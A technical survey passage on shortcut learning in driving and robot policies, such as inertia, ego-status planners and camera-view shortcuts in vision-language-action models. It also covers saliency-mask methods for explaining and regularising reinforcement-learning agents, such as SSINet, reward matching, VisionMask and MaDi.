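The same kind of cue can also arise without anyone planting it. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, recorded a program driving for 100 hours in CARLA and trained policies on a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". In the recordings, a car that is stationary at one moment is nearly always stationary at the next. The policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues called this the *inertia problem*. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) uses the term as another name for the copycat problem.

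The cue here is the speed reading, a number that enters the network separately from the image, so a mask that covers only the image cannot mark it.

Codevilla and colleagues counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. They report that these failures became more common with more training data, but their detailed results are more mixed. On empty streets in an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the share of episodes that ran out of time rose from 4 per cent with 10 hours of data to 42 per cent with 100 hours. In the same town with familiar weather, it fell from 12.67 to 7.67 per cent. The random seed also made a large difference. Of two otherwise identical policies, one hit other vehicles more often and the other ran out of time more often.

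To reduce the problem, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn visual signs of how fast the car should be moving, such as free road ahead or a traffic light's colour. In the unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets, from 54 to 56 per cent in regular traffic and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart. Wen and colleagues used the same remedy in all their CARLA policies in 2021, but giving a policy earlier images still did harm when it also received the car's speed.

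A policy can avoid these failures. Kieto's small policy, whose inputs included five recent images and the car's speed, learned from about 3.3 hours of recordings and drove in CARLA for hours without a collision. However, it was alone on the road, and only 2 per cent of its training examples involved braking, so the conditions that produce inertia were largely absent. The software that collected the recordings also drew green route markers on the road, where the camera could see them. A policy could learn to steer by these markers instead of the lane, and a mask could show whether it had, because the markers occupy definite parts of the image.

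### Planning without looking at the road

Researchers have compared many driving systems using *open-loop* tests, in which the system receives a moment from a real recording and plans the car's path for the next few seconds. Its score depends mainly on how far the plan is from the path the human driver took. The plan never moves the car, so errors cannot build up.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, showed that a system can do well on an open-loop test without sensing its surroundings. They used nuScenes, a popular collection of recordings from real streets, to train a simple network on the car's past path, speed and similar data, with no camera or laser scanner. Its average distance error was about 20 per cent lower than that of systems that processed the surroundings.

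The past path came from a human driver, which may have given the network an unfair advantage. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore removed it in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* and kept only the speed, acceleration, turning data and driving command. They compared this network, Ego-MLP, with UniAD and VAD, two leading systems that used cameras as well as the car's own motion. They also introduced a measure of how often planned paths cross the edge of the road. The table gives averages over plans of one, two and three seconds, and lower is better for every measure.

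| Planner | Distance from human path (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Ego-MLP, without cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

On the two usual measures, the network without cameras performs about as well as the systems with them. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to the data, since 73.9 per cent of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. The systems with cameras score consistently better only on the new measure.

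A planner with cameras might still rely on them even if another planner does well without them, so Li and colleagues tested this directly by changing the inputs of the trained VAD system. When they blanked the images, VAD could no longer detect anything around the car, but its plans hardly got worse. When they changed the speed reading instead, the plans changed a great deal, and at a false speed of 100 metres per second they became wildly impractical.

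The car's speed, a non-visual input, isn't spurious in itself, because a driver needs to know it. The shortcut is using speed instead of the road. High weight on the speed reading would therefore not be a concern. The warning sign would be very low weight on all the camera images, because the mask would then be missing a goal-relevant feature, as with the ball in Pong.

Researchers disagreed about what these results mean for open-loop tests. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argued that the tests remain meaningful and efficient, and that the problem is the choice of test data and measures. The table supports part of this argument, since a better measure did separate the planners. Li and colleagues, however, considered results on nuScenes unreliable even for systems that don't receive the car's motion.

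### Cues that fill the whole image

Some cues, such as brightness, cover the whole image rather than one region. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe how a reinforcement learning policy can come to rely on such a cue. Roads are busy by day and quiet at night, so the policy can learn to treat brightness as a sign of traffic and may then fail on a busy road after dark. Brightness and traffic are correlated only because of hidden factors, namely the position of the sun and people's habits. Ding and colleagues trained policies to handle the worst plausible change in such factors, and these policies did better than the alternatives on eight simulated driving and robot tasks.

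Robots can rely on camera viewpoint in a similar way. Many current robots use *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The instruction is supposed to determine the task. But if every demonstration of a task comes from the same camera position, the view also identifies the task, and the model can learn to ignore the instruction.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found signs of reliance on the wrong cue in models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. In a simulator, they told three such models to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead picked up a can of Coke, a task that appears only in a different part of the collection. Xing and colleagues traced the problem to the training data. Scenes within each laboratory's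 dataset look much alike, and the datasets overlap little with one another, which they call *fragmentation*.

They derived a formula for how strongly these properties tie tasks to views. Suppose two equally large datasets have no tasks and no views in common, and tasks and views vary independently within each. The view then reveals which dataset an episode belongs to, which amounts to one bit of information about the task. Dividing this bit by the average entropy of tasks and views, a measure of their variety, gives

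*strength of correlation* = 4 / (*C* + 4),

where *C* is the sum of the entropies of tasks and views within the two datasets. With one task and one view in each dataset, *C* is 0 and the correlation is perfect, at 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common views in each, every entropy is 2 bits, *C* is 8 and the correlation falls to one third. Even then, the view still identifies the dataset with certainty. Variety only means that it leaves more about the task open. Removing the information itself requires overlap, such as the same task filmed from both views.

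Experiments in a simulator mostly supported this account. More variety within each dataset and smaller differences between datasets reduced shortcuts in three kinds of model, although varying the object positions did not help a model that received no instructions. Variety can also do harm, as when Xing and colleagues increased the number of views from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own view. A model called MiniVLA then no longer succeeded at all when tasks were paired with different views.

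They then fine-tuned π₀, a model pretrained on large robot datasets, on a real robot arm with two objects, each filmed from a different camera. When they swapped the cameras, the robot succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts and scored 0.6 on a human rating of how far it followed the view instead of the instruction. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, raised success to 75 per cent and lowered the rating to 0. Computer-generated images of each scene from the other camera's position also helped, with 55 per cent success and a rating of 0.15. The overlap provided by the third object gave the model evidence that the camera need not determine the task, even though it added no examples of the original tasks from the other camera.

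### Crossed tests and shortcut rate

Swapping cameras in this way is a *crossed test*. In training, task A appears with cue A and task B with cue B, and the test swaps the cues. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests to measure the *shortcut rate*, the share of crossed episodes in which the robot attempts the task suggested by the cue instead of the one in the instruction, whether or not it succeeds. In the paper's first experiment, the two tasks involve bowls in different places, and an episode counts as a shortcut if the gripper is nearer to the wrong bowl when it first closes.

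The table shows results for the largest difference in viewpoint, as percentages averaged over three training runs. The first number in each cell is for ordinary training, and the second is for *task scrubbing*, a method meant to make models rely more on the instruction.

| Model | Success on trained pairs | Success on crossed pairs | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 70 → 69 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 |
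| π₀.₅ | 66 → 45 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 |
| MiniVLA | 50 → 44 | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37 → 66 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 |
| SmolVLA | 62 → 74 | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 |

With ordinary training, π₀ and SmolVLA both did badly on crossed pairs. π₀ reached for the wrong bowl almost every time, while SmolVLA never did and failed in some other way. Success rates alone would not show this difference.

A robot could have a shortcut rate of 50 per cent without using the cue if it always reached for the same bowl, whatever the view or instruction. Such a robot would also choose the wrong bowl in half of the trained pairs, so this can't explain the results for π₀, which succeeded on 70 per cent of trained pairs and had a shortcut rate of 99 per cent. The evidence for a shortcut is weaker for SmolVLA-V1, which succeeded on 37 per cent of trained pairs and had a shortcut rate of 45 per cent, with a large spread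 between training runs.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with another model, which never completed the instructed task in crossed tests and scored 0.73 for following the view. After the researchers trained it to predict a summary of the coming scene that stays the same when the camera, lighting or background changes, its success rate rose to 0.58 and its score for following the view fell to 0.05.

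Kim and colleagues also compared models on ordinary robustness tests, which are harder to interpret than crossed tests. The success rate of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 95.3 to 10.4 per cent when the camera position changed, but only to 93.6 per cent when the background changed. A new camera position changes where everything appears in the image, so the robot may simply have misjudged where to reach. A crossed test uses only views from the model's training and records which task the robot attempts.

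Gerigk and colleagues repeated their test with other cues. In a second simulator, one task had a brown background and the other a white one. Four of the five models had a shortcut rate of 100 per cent, and the fifth, SmolVLA, had a rate of 0. On a real robot, the colour of a cup indicated whether to place it on the left or the right. In a second version, one of the tasks also had a blue towel in the background. With the towel added, SmolVLA-V1's shortcut rate rose from 17.5 to 100 per cent, and SmolVLA's rose from 0 to 27.5 per cent. These figures come from one training run per condition and 40 crossed episodes each.

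The robot doesn't need the regions occupied by the towel and the backgrounds, so weight there would be suspicious. The cup is harder to judge because the robot must look at it to grasp it, and, as with the yellow gem, a mask would not show which of the cup's properties the robot uses. If the cue is the viewpoint, it affects the position and shape of everything in the image, so the weight could fall on the bowls and the gripper and look reasonable. In all these cases, a mask that also covered the words of the instruction could be more informative, since a robot that follows the cue has little need for them.

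The models had learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone can't explain why some took the shortcut and others didn't. Replacing the part of SmolVLA that processes images and language was enough to change its behaviour. Gerigk and colleagues compared a model's internal state at the start of a crossed episode with its average state for each of the two trained pairs. To calculate what they call the *action margin*, they took the state's distance from the average for the pair with the same instruction, subtracted its distance from the average for the pair with the same cue, and divided the result by the distance between the two averages. A positive margin means that the state is closer to the average for the pair with the same cue. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, higher margins tended to accompany higher shortcut rates (rank correlation 0.83). The margin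 can be measured without moving the robot.

They then blocked information from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time. In the early layers of all three models, image information pushed the internal state towards the cue. In SmolVLA, information from the instruction largely reversed this in later layers. In the models that took the shortcut, this correction was weak or went the wrong way.

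In task scrubbing, a small additional network is trained to identify the task from the image features, while the part of the model that produces those features is trained to make this difficult. This makes the image a less stable guide to the task, so the instruction becomes easier to use. One of the three π₀.₅ runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90 per cent after this training. Even in models that no longer followed the cue, a simple classifier could still identify the task from the image features, so finding a cue in a model's internal features does not show that the cue controls its actions.

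Gerigk and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, penalising models for the amount of *attention* they paid to the image. Attention here means the weights a network uses to combine information from different parts of its input. They also measured how much the instruction shifted the model's internal state compared with the visual cue. The instruction's share of the effect rose above 90 per cent in every model, and the SmolVLA models stopped taking the shortcut. But π₀ still followed the cue in 68 per cent of crossed episodes and π₀.₅ in 79 per cent, so neither low attention to the image nor a large internal effect of the instruction guaranteed that the robot would do as instructed.

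## How can a mask be fitted to a trained agent?

Fitting a post hoc mask leaves the agent unchanged, so it can be used to explain an agent that people already use. The alternative is to retrain the agent to produce its own explanations, which Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, describe as very expensive and liable to harm the agent's performance. Post hoc methods need a frozen agent, observations and a rule for judging whether a masked image keeps what matters, and they differ mainly in that rule.

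### Matching the agent's actions

The method that Shi and colleagues published in 2020, SSINet, uses action matching. It treats the agent's network as two parts: a *feature extractor*, which condenses the image into a small grid of numbers, and an *action predictor*, which turns those numbers into an action. There are four steps:

1. Train both parts by reinforcement learning, then freeze them.
2. Let the frozen agent act, and record 50,000 images together with the actions it chose.
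3. Attach a new network, the *decoder*, to the frozen feature extractor. The decoder expands the condensed features into a mask with the same height and width as the image.
4. Multiply each recorded image by its mask, give the result to the frozen agent, and adjust the decoder until the agent acts much as it did on the full image.

The recorded actions take the place of human labels. For an image *s* with mask *m*, training minimises

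*loss* = ½ ‖π(*m* ⊙ *s*) − π(*s*)‖² + α ‖*m*‖₁.

Here π(*s*) is the agent's action on the full image, a list of numbers such as speed and steering angle, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is half the squared difference between the actions on the masked and the full image. If the speed stays the same but the steering changes from 0.5 to 0.3, this term is 0.02. The second term is α times the sum of the mask's weights. Shi and colleagues set α to 0.04.

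With both terms, the mask keeps a pixel only if darkening it would change the agent's action enough to outweigh the reduction in the mask's size. A mask that let everything through would be perfect if only the first term were used, as would a completely black mask if only the second were used.

A larger α therefore gives a smaller mask. Shi and colleagues tested this in Duckietown, a driving simulator in which a small car follows the right-hand lane. As they raised α, the mask narrowed to the inner sides of the lane lines, and nearby lines stayed in it longer than distant ones. They treat the order in which features drop out as a ranking of importance, but it ranks features by their effect on the recorded actions. So a spurious cue with a small effect in training would drop out early, even if it had a large effect on a new road.

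The weights can mislead in other ways too. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, notes that dimming the whole mask reduces this kind of size penalty. A low weight may then mean only that the agent can cope with a darker picture. A mask that blackens pixels also can't hide an object that is already black. In the game Tennis, where the important objects are black, Shi and colleagues had to brighten every pixel slightly before fitting the mask.

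SSINet applies the same weight to every colour channel of a pixel. In the Atari games, where the agent receives the last four frames, it also applies the same mask to all four. The mask therefore can't show whether the agent relies on red or green, or on an old frame or the latest one.

*Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2021) removed the second limit by weighting each frame separately. In a driving game, other cars received high weights in the latest two frames, which together show how fast the cars are moving. When the researchers hid parts of any single earlier frame, the agent's performance barely changed, but it nearly collapsed when they hid parts of the latest three.

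They also changed the loss so that it adds up errors over 64-step episodes and compares the agent's estimates of future reward as well as its actions. Masks fitted this way reproduced the agent's behaviour more closely than masks fitted to separate images. However, the training images still come from the original agent's play, so the loss doesn't include the errors that build up when the masked agent acts for itself.

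### When the masked agent does better

In 2020, Shi and colleagues trained their Duckietown agent on one map and tested it on ten, including the training map. The maps combine five routes with two kinds of scenery, grassland with a few ducks or a city with water, trees and buildings. The masked agent earned more reward than the original agent on every map except a city map with S-shaped bends, where it earned less. In the 2021 work, masked agents earned at least as much as the original agents.

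Shi and colleagues conclude that the masks keep the information relevant to the task and filter out the rest. This is useful if the goal is a better driver, but it is a problem if the mask is meant to describe the original agent. If that agent had ignored everything the mask hides, hiding it would have changed nothing. The higher reward suggests that the original agent responded to some of the hidden regions and drove worse because of them.

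The mask leaves out part of what influences the agent, and that part may include the spurious cues an auditor is looking for. To find them, the auditor could restore the hidden regions one at a time and check which ones lower the reward.

Shi and colleagues also trained new agents that could see only the pixels one method had marked. In Seaquest, agents limited to SSINet's pixels averaged 2,357 points, compared with 1,830 for a saliency method that blurs parts of the image and 836 for one that uses the network's gradients. The test shows whether a new agent can learn from the marked pixels alone, but not whether the original agent used them. For example, a map that marked only the scoreboard in Sonic would pass the test on the training levels.

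### From lane lines to lake and grass

The Duckietown agent failed on some new maps. On two of the city maps, the car had to turn left at a corner surrounded by grass and a lake, which it never had to do on the training map. The mask's weight gradually moved from the white edge line to the lake and the grass, and the car got stuck. Shi and colleagues call this *attention shift* and offer it as an explanation for the agent's poor performance on new maps.

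The lake can't have been a spurious cue, because the training map had no lake for the agent to associate with reward. At most, the agent responded to unfamiliar scenery as if it were something it had seen in training. This fault differs from a shortcut, although the two can look the same in a mask.

The shift might also be a result of the failure instead of its cause, since a car that drifts out of its lane has less of the line and more of the grass in its camera's view. The decoder could also be at fault, because it too was working outside the conditions it was trained on. One of the two maps was the S-bend city map, the only one where the masked agent did worse than the original, so the mask may have been least accurate there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that a network trained to predict masks is an additional model whose validity needs checking.

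The evidence for attention shift is mainly a few image sequences. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as typical of work on saliency maps in reinforcement learning, where researchers usually take one agent, pick a few situations and interpret the maps by eye.

### Matching rewards instead of actions

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that action matching explains the neural network rather than the agent's pursuit of reward. In one example, a car can avoid an oncoming vehicle by moving left by either 0.12 or 0.15, and both movements earn the same reward. Action matching penalises the difference between them, so the mask may have to keep details that only determine the exact steering angle.

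In their second example, Yang and colleagues describe two agents that both move right when they see the same picture of falling balls, one to catch a ball and the other to avoid one. They argue that action matching would give both agents the same explanation, because their actions are the same.

They proposed reward matching as an alternative. The frozen agent chooses one action from the full image and another from the masked image, and the environment returns a reward for each. The mask should make the two rewards equal while staying small, which means maximising

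−( *R*(*s*, *a*) − *R*(*s*, *ã*) )² − α ‖*m*‖₁,

where *a* is the action on the full image, *ã* is the action on the masked one and *R* is the reward.

Ordinary training can't do this, because the environment's code doesn't show how a small change in the action would change the reward. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the mask network itself by reinforcement learning, with the expression above as its objective. They reset the environment after every step, because different actions lead to different images and the comparison requires the same starting point. This method needs an environment that can score two actions from the same situation, while action matching needs only the agent and recordings of what it saw.

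Comparing rewards over a single step is also less informative when rewards are rare. In Pong, only 1.36 per cent of steps gave a nonzero reward. In most of the others, any two actions earn the same reward, so the comparison only pushes the mask to shrink. The pit in the side-scrolling game raises a similar problem, because an agent that fails to jump may lose nothing until it falls a few steps later.

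Yang and colleagues report that their method still produced plausible masks in games with rare rewards. They also offer a version that compares the total reward over several steps. The agent chooses its first action from the masked image and later actions from full images. With ten steps in Duckietown, the masks marked the same lane lines, but further down the road.

New agents that could see only the pixels marked by reward matching averaged 2,561 points in Seaquest, somewhat more than agents that could see only the pixels marked by SSINet. The two methods gave nearly equal results in Enduro and Space Invaders. They differed more clearly in Duckietown.

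### The lane-line tests

A Duckietown road has a white line on each side and a yellow line in the middle. For the same agent, action matching marked all three lines, while reward matching marked mainly the right white line. To find out which lines mattered, Yang and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the agent's return over 100 random seeds.

| Line | Marked by action matching | Marked by reward matching | Effect of removing it on return |
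|---|---|---|---|
| Left white | Yes | Only when no other line is in view | Slight fall |
| Middle yellow | Yes | No | Hardly any change |
| Right white | Yes | Yes | Sharp fall |

The returns are consistent with the reward-matching mask. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lane's fixed width, which makes it possible to work out the positions of the other lines from the right line alone.

They then trained a new agent on a road without a yellow line and fitted an action-matching mask to it. The mask still marked the yellow line. They take this as further proof that action matching marks irrelevant features, because an agent trained without the line can't have learned to use it.

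Fitting an action-matching mask by reinforcement learning tested whether the training procedure caused the difference between the two methods. This mask also marked the yellow line. Changing α did not remove the difference either.

Finally, Yang and colleagues tested how the yellow line affects matching actions by comparing the agent's actions on full and masked images for each version of the road. The two sets of actions differed more when the yellow line was missing and less when the road had two extra yellow lines. They suggest that the line helps the agent locate itself precisely and so repeat exactly the same action.

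These tests show that the agent's return hardly depends on the yellow line, but not that the agent ignores it. If the line helps reproduce the agent's exact actions, those actions probably depend on it, and action matching correctly marks it. The result for the retrained agent does not prove that its mask is wrong either. A network that never saw a yellow line in training may still respond to one, for instance because it resembles a white line. Comparing that agent's actions with and without the yellow line would show whether the mask was wrong.

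The marks that Yang and colleagues call redundant may be the useful ones for finding spurious cues. Suppose the car steers mostly by the right line and slightly by a row of billboards that follows the road. On the training road, the billboards hardly affect the reward, so reward matching would leave them out. On a road where the billboards stand elsewhere, the car could steer off course. Action matching could mark the billboards in advance, but it would also mark many harmless features.

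A feature can also be unsafe to rely on even if it has a large effect on return. Keeping a fixed distance from the right line works in Duckietown because every lane has the same width. If the car were also meant to drive on roads with other lane widths, this rule would be a shortcut, and the reward-matching mask would correctly show that the agent's return depends on it.

Yang and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary. Action matching helps people predict what the agent will do, and reward matching identifies what the agent needs to maintain its performance. But reward matching doesn't prevent attention shift. On a zigzag turn the agent had not seen in training, the reward-matching mask also moved to the grass.

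### Contrasting chosen and rejected actions

An agent may choose an action only narrowly over another, so a mask for the chosen action alone can omit what decided between them. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, address this with VisionMask, a network that produces a separate mask for every available action. The agent stays frozen, and recorded pairs of images and actions again serve as training data. The loss combines four requirements:

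- On the image masked for the chosen action, the agent should prefer that action to all others.
- Images masked for the rejected actions should give less support to the chosen action.
- On the *inverted* masks, which hide what the ordinary masks keep and keep what they hide, the agent should have no preference between actions.
- The masks should cover only a small part of the image, such as 10 per cent.

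In the side-scrolling game, the mask for jumping might keep the pit, while the mask for running might keep the flat ground. An image showing only the flat ground should not make the agent jump.

Inverted masks could help find spurious cues. Suppose an agent jumps if it sees the pit or if the timer reads 12. SSINet can keep the pit, drop the timer and still reproduce every jump, because its loss measures only whether the kept part is sufficient. With VisionMask, a dropped timer would remain visible in the inverted image and still make the agent jump, which raises the loss, so the mask should keep both cues. Requiring indifference on the inverted image works less well for agents with a default action, such as always running right, because they would favor that action even on an empty image.

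Zuo, Khan and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments. *Same action* is the percentage of images on which the agent takes its original action when it sees only the masked image. *Insertion* is the average probability the agent gives that action as pixels are added in order of importance, so higher is better. *Deletion* is the average as pixels are removed in the same order, so lower is better. Each cell gives VisionMask's result first, then the best result from any other method.

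| Environment | Same action (%) | Insertion (%) | Deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 95.9 / 92.2 | 67.6 / 49.0 | 20.4 / 18.9 |
| Enduro | 98.7 / 90.3 | 41.2 / 39.1 | 32.9 / 33.3 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 / 95.3 | 34.3 / 30.0 | 6.4 / 7.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 / 97.6 | 62.8 / 59.2 | 17.0 / 18.8 |
| VizDoom | 87.8 / 84.2 | 18.1 / 17.6 | 14.2 / 14.4 |
| Highway driving | 98.1 / 97.6 | 25.8 / 25.6 | 19.8 / 20.0 |

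VisionMask scores best on all but one measure, though several margins are small. The percentage of unchanged actions also means little without the size of the mask. For example, RISE, which tests random masks, spread its weight almost evenly over the image and still preserved the action in 80.5 to 92.6 per cent of cases.

The scores also depend on what fills the hidden pixels. For Mario, the insertion score was 67.5 with the game's background colour and 51.7 with black. Using the background colour avoids the difficulty with black objects in Tennis, but someone has to choose that colour for each game.

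Adding the inverted masks made almost no difference in Mario. The insertion score was 56.7 without them and 56.5 with them, and it rose to 67.6 only when the researchers added the size limit. Mario may have had few duplicate cues for the inverted masks to detect.

Some tests on single images removed objects that VisionMask had marked. In one, Mario moved left, apparently to avoid a piranha plant, but jumped right once the plant was gone. In Enduro, a car accelerated after the researchers removed the car in front. In Seaquest, the mask marked a shark and the oxygen bar, and the submarine stopped firing when the researchers removed the shark. These changes are evidence that the masks marked objects the agents relied on in those three situations, though a sensible player would also watch those objects.

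Zuo, Khan and colleagues also showed nine examples to 63 people, more than 89 per cent of whom found the masks helpful for understanding the agent's decisions. The masks therefore looked informative, but people could find a mask helpful that matched their own idea of good play but missed a cue the agent was using.

### Testing regions directly

Some later methods need no mask network. They change parts of the input and measure how the frozen system responds, which avoids the risk that a trained decoder is wrong on unfamiliar images. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* for driving systems that plan a path from six camera images. Their method divides the images into small regions and selects them one by one. With a good selection, the planned path stays nearly the same when the system sees only those regions and changes substantially when they are missing.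 They warn that regions that meet only the first condition may be redundant background.

They then measured how concentrated the importance was within and across the cameras, and tested whether this predicted planning errors on the nuScenes recordings. For three systems, these measures scored 0.77 at predicting whether a planned path would hit an obstacle, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the number and layout of objects in the scene scored only 0.55 to 0.64.

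Before calculating these measures, Yang, Liu and colleagues scale the importance values to add up to 1. A system that hardly uses its cameras could therefore get the same map as one that depends on them. The map would not help identify a planner like VAD, which Li and colleagues found hardly needed its camera images.

In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the robot model π₀.₅ by blurring random patches of its camera images 100 times and recording how much its intended movement changed. They then calculated what share of the most important patches lay on irrelevant things such as walls, reflections and distracting objects. Across 41 simulated tasks, the success rate tended to be lower when this share was higher (correlation −0.77).

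That figure is the strongest of five, each obtained with a different cut-off for "most important". The 41 tasks include both familiar and new ones, and an unfamiliar task could both lower the success rate and scatter the important patches. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that attention to irrelevant regions caused the failures.

To calculate the share, Zhang and colleagues also need labels for the irrelevant regions. A simulator can supply these exactly. Without a simulator, they usually have to come from another model that divides images into objects, and that model's mistakes affect the result. The method takes 5.18 seconds per decision, compared with 0.079 for the robot model alone, so it suits checks before or after use rather than during it.

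Both methods measure changes in the next plan or movement, as action matching does. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) is closer to reward matching because it changes a robot's inputs during a task and follows the effects through later states and actions to the task's final success. It also treats each kind of input separately, which could help with robots that ignore their instructions.

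## What do masks learned together with the policy show?

A built-in mask shows what the policy can use and, unlike a post hoc mask, also limits it, because the policy receives only the masked image. If the timer has a weight of exactly 0 in every frame, the policy can't read it.

A low weight does not guarantee that the policy ignores a feature. At a weight of 0.1, the digits keep a tenth of their brightness, and the next layer can restore it by multiplying by ten. A mask can also encode information about the parts it removes, a problem that *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes for models that select part of their input and predict from it. A high weight shows only that the policy can use a feature, not that it does.

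### Learning a mask from reward

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) places a small network, the Masker, in front of an agent with a policy and a critic. The Masker has three layers and increases the agent's parameter count by about 0.2 per cent. It takes one frame at a time and gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1, which applies to all three colour values.

The Masker has no loss of its own. It learns from the critic's loss, which in simplified form is

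*loss* = ( *Q*(*M*(*s*) ⊙ *s*, *a*) − ( *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) ) )².

*M*(*s*) is the mask for observation *s*, and *Q* is the critic's estimate of the return after action *a*. Adding the reward *r* to the discounted estimate *V* for the next observation *s*′ gives a slightly better-informed estimate. If *Q* is 50 and this second estimate is 53, the loss is (53 − 50)² = 9.

The Masker's loss has no term for the size of the mask, unlike the loss of SSINet, the post hoc method. If the Masker hides something the critic needs, the critic's estimates get worse, and training leads the Masker to show it again. But an irrelevant pixel that never changes doesn't worsen those estimates, so the loss doesn't train the Masker to hide it.

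Data augmentation makes it useful for MaDi to hide irrelevant pixels. During training, MaDi blends frames half and half with random photographs, so the irrelevant pixels in a stored frame have new values each time the frame is reused, while the return stays the same. Hiding those pixels gives the critic a steadier input.

Grooten and colleagues tested this on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The agents trained against a plain background and were tested against video backgrounds. The table shows the average return over the six tasks, with five training runs for each.

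| | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 175 | 481 |
| Mask | 183 | 664 |

Grooten and colleagues used no labels and write that the reward alone is enough to learn the masks. Without augmentation, however, the mask hardly improved the return.

They define a *distraction* as a pixel that can take any value without changing the optimal policy or its expected return. This definition is hard to apply to the pit and the timer, because it depends on what an optimal policy would do if the timer showed a different number above the same pit, which never happens in the training level. A policy that follows the pit and one that follows the timer are both optimal in training, but only the second would respond to the changed number.

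*DeGuV* (2025), a later masking method for robots, relies on a similar argument that reducing the critic's error also masks distractions, because distractions don't affect the optimal estimates. But that premise implies only that masking distractions doesn't increase the error. MaDi's results without augmentation suggest that something else in training must favor masking.

### Training an agent on its own saliency map

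*Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) used masks in training without masking the policy's input. The method computes a saliency map of the critic and turns it into a mask *m* by setting the most salient pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. According to Grooten and colleagues, users of the method often hide 95 to 98 per cent of the pixels.

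The method has two additional losses. The first makes the critic's estimate on the masked image agree with its estimate on the full image:

*critic loss* + λ ( *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*m* ⊙ *s*, *a*) )²,

where λ sets the importance of agreement. The second trains the agent to predict its own saliency map from an augmented image. If *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability that pixel *i* is among the salient ones, this loss is the average over all pixels of

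−[ *m*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *m*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ) ].

The two losses are meant to reinforce each other. The first sharpens the saliency map, which gives the second a clearer target, and the second improves the features the critic uses. On five control tasks with difficult video backgrounds, the average return was 126 with neither loss, 362 with the first, 375 with the second and 747 with both.

Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes reasonably good saliency maps at the start. If an agent in Sonic began by relying on the scoreboard, the map would highlight the scoreboard and the first loss would strengthen that reliance. Their experiments didn't test this, because the training background was fixed and couldn't indicate how well the agent was doing.

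The policy still receives the full image after training, so the predicted map indicates what is relevant but does not limit what the policy can use. Later comparisons were also less favourable to this method. On six tasks with easier videos, Grooten and colleagues measured an average return of 778 for it, 845 for augmentation without a mask and 863 for MaDi. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation*, found that the same method averaged 676 on five tasks with unseen backgrounds, against 786 for their own. They suggest that the agent's internal features still contained parts of the background.

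Huang and colleagues reduced the correlations directly by counting some training examples more than others. In their example, heavy objects tend to lie lower than light ones, so a robot may learn to set its grip by height instead of weight. Their method makes the two features less correlated, but it requires examples that break the pattern.

### Limiting the paths through a network

In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) mask connections inside the policy instead of pixels. Their network first turns the image into a grid of features, each with its position. Several attention layers then combine information from different positions. A learned mask opens (1) or closes (0) the connection between each pair of positions in each layer.

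Information from one part of the image can reach the output directly or through other positions, so closing one connection may not remove its influence. Horsch and colleagues therefore count all the open paths from input to output, which they can do by multiplying the layers' tables of zeros and ones. They add this term to the usual reinforcement learning loss:

*mask loss* = ( α − *open paths* / *maximum possible paths* )².

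Here α is the target share of open paths, normally 0.05. If a quarter of the paths are open, the loss is 0.2², or 0.04. If only 1 per cent are open, it is 0.0016, so the term penalises having too few open paths as well as too many. It doesn't limit how much of the image the policy uses, because the open 5 per cent could include paths from every position.

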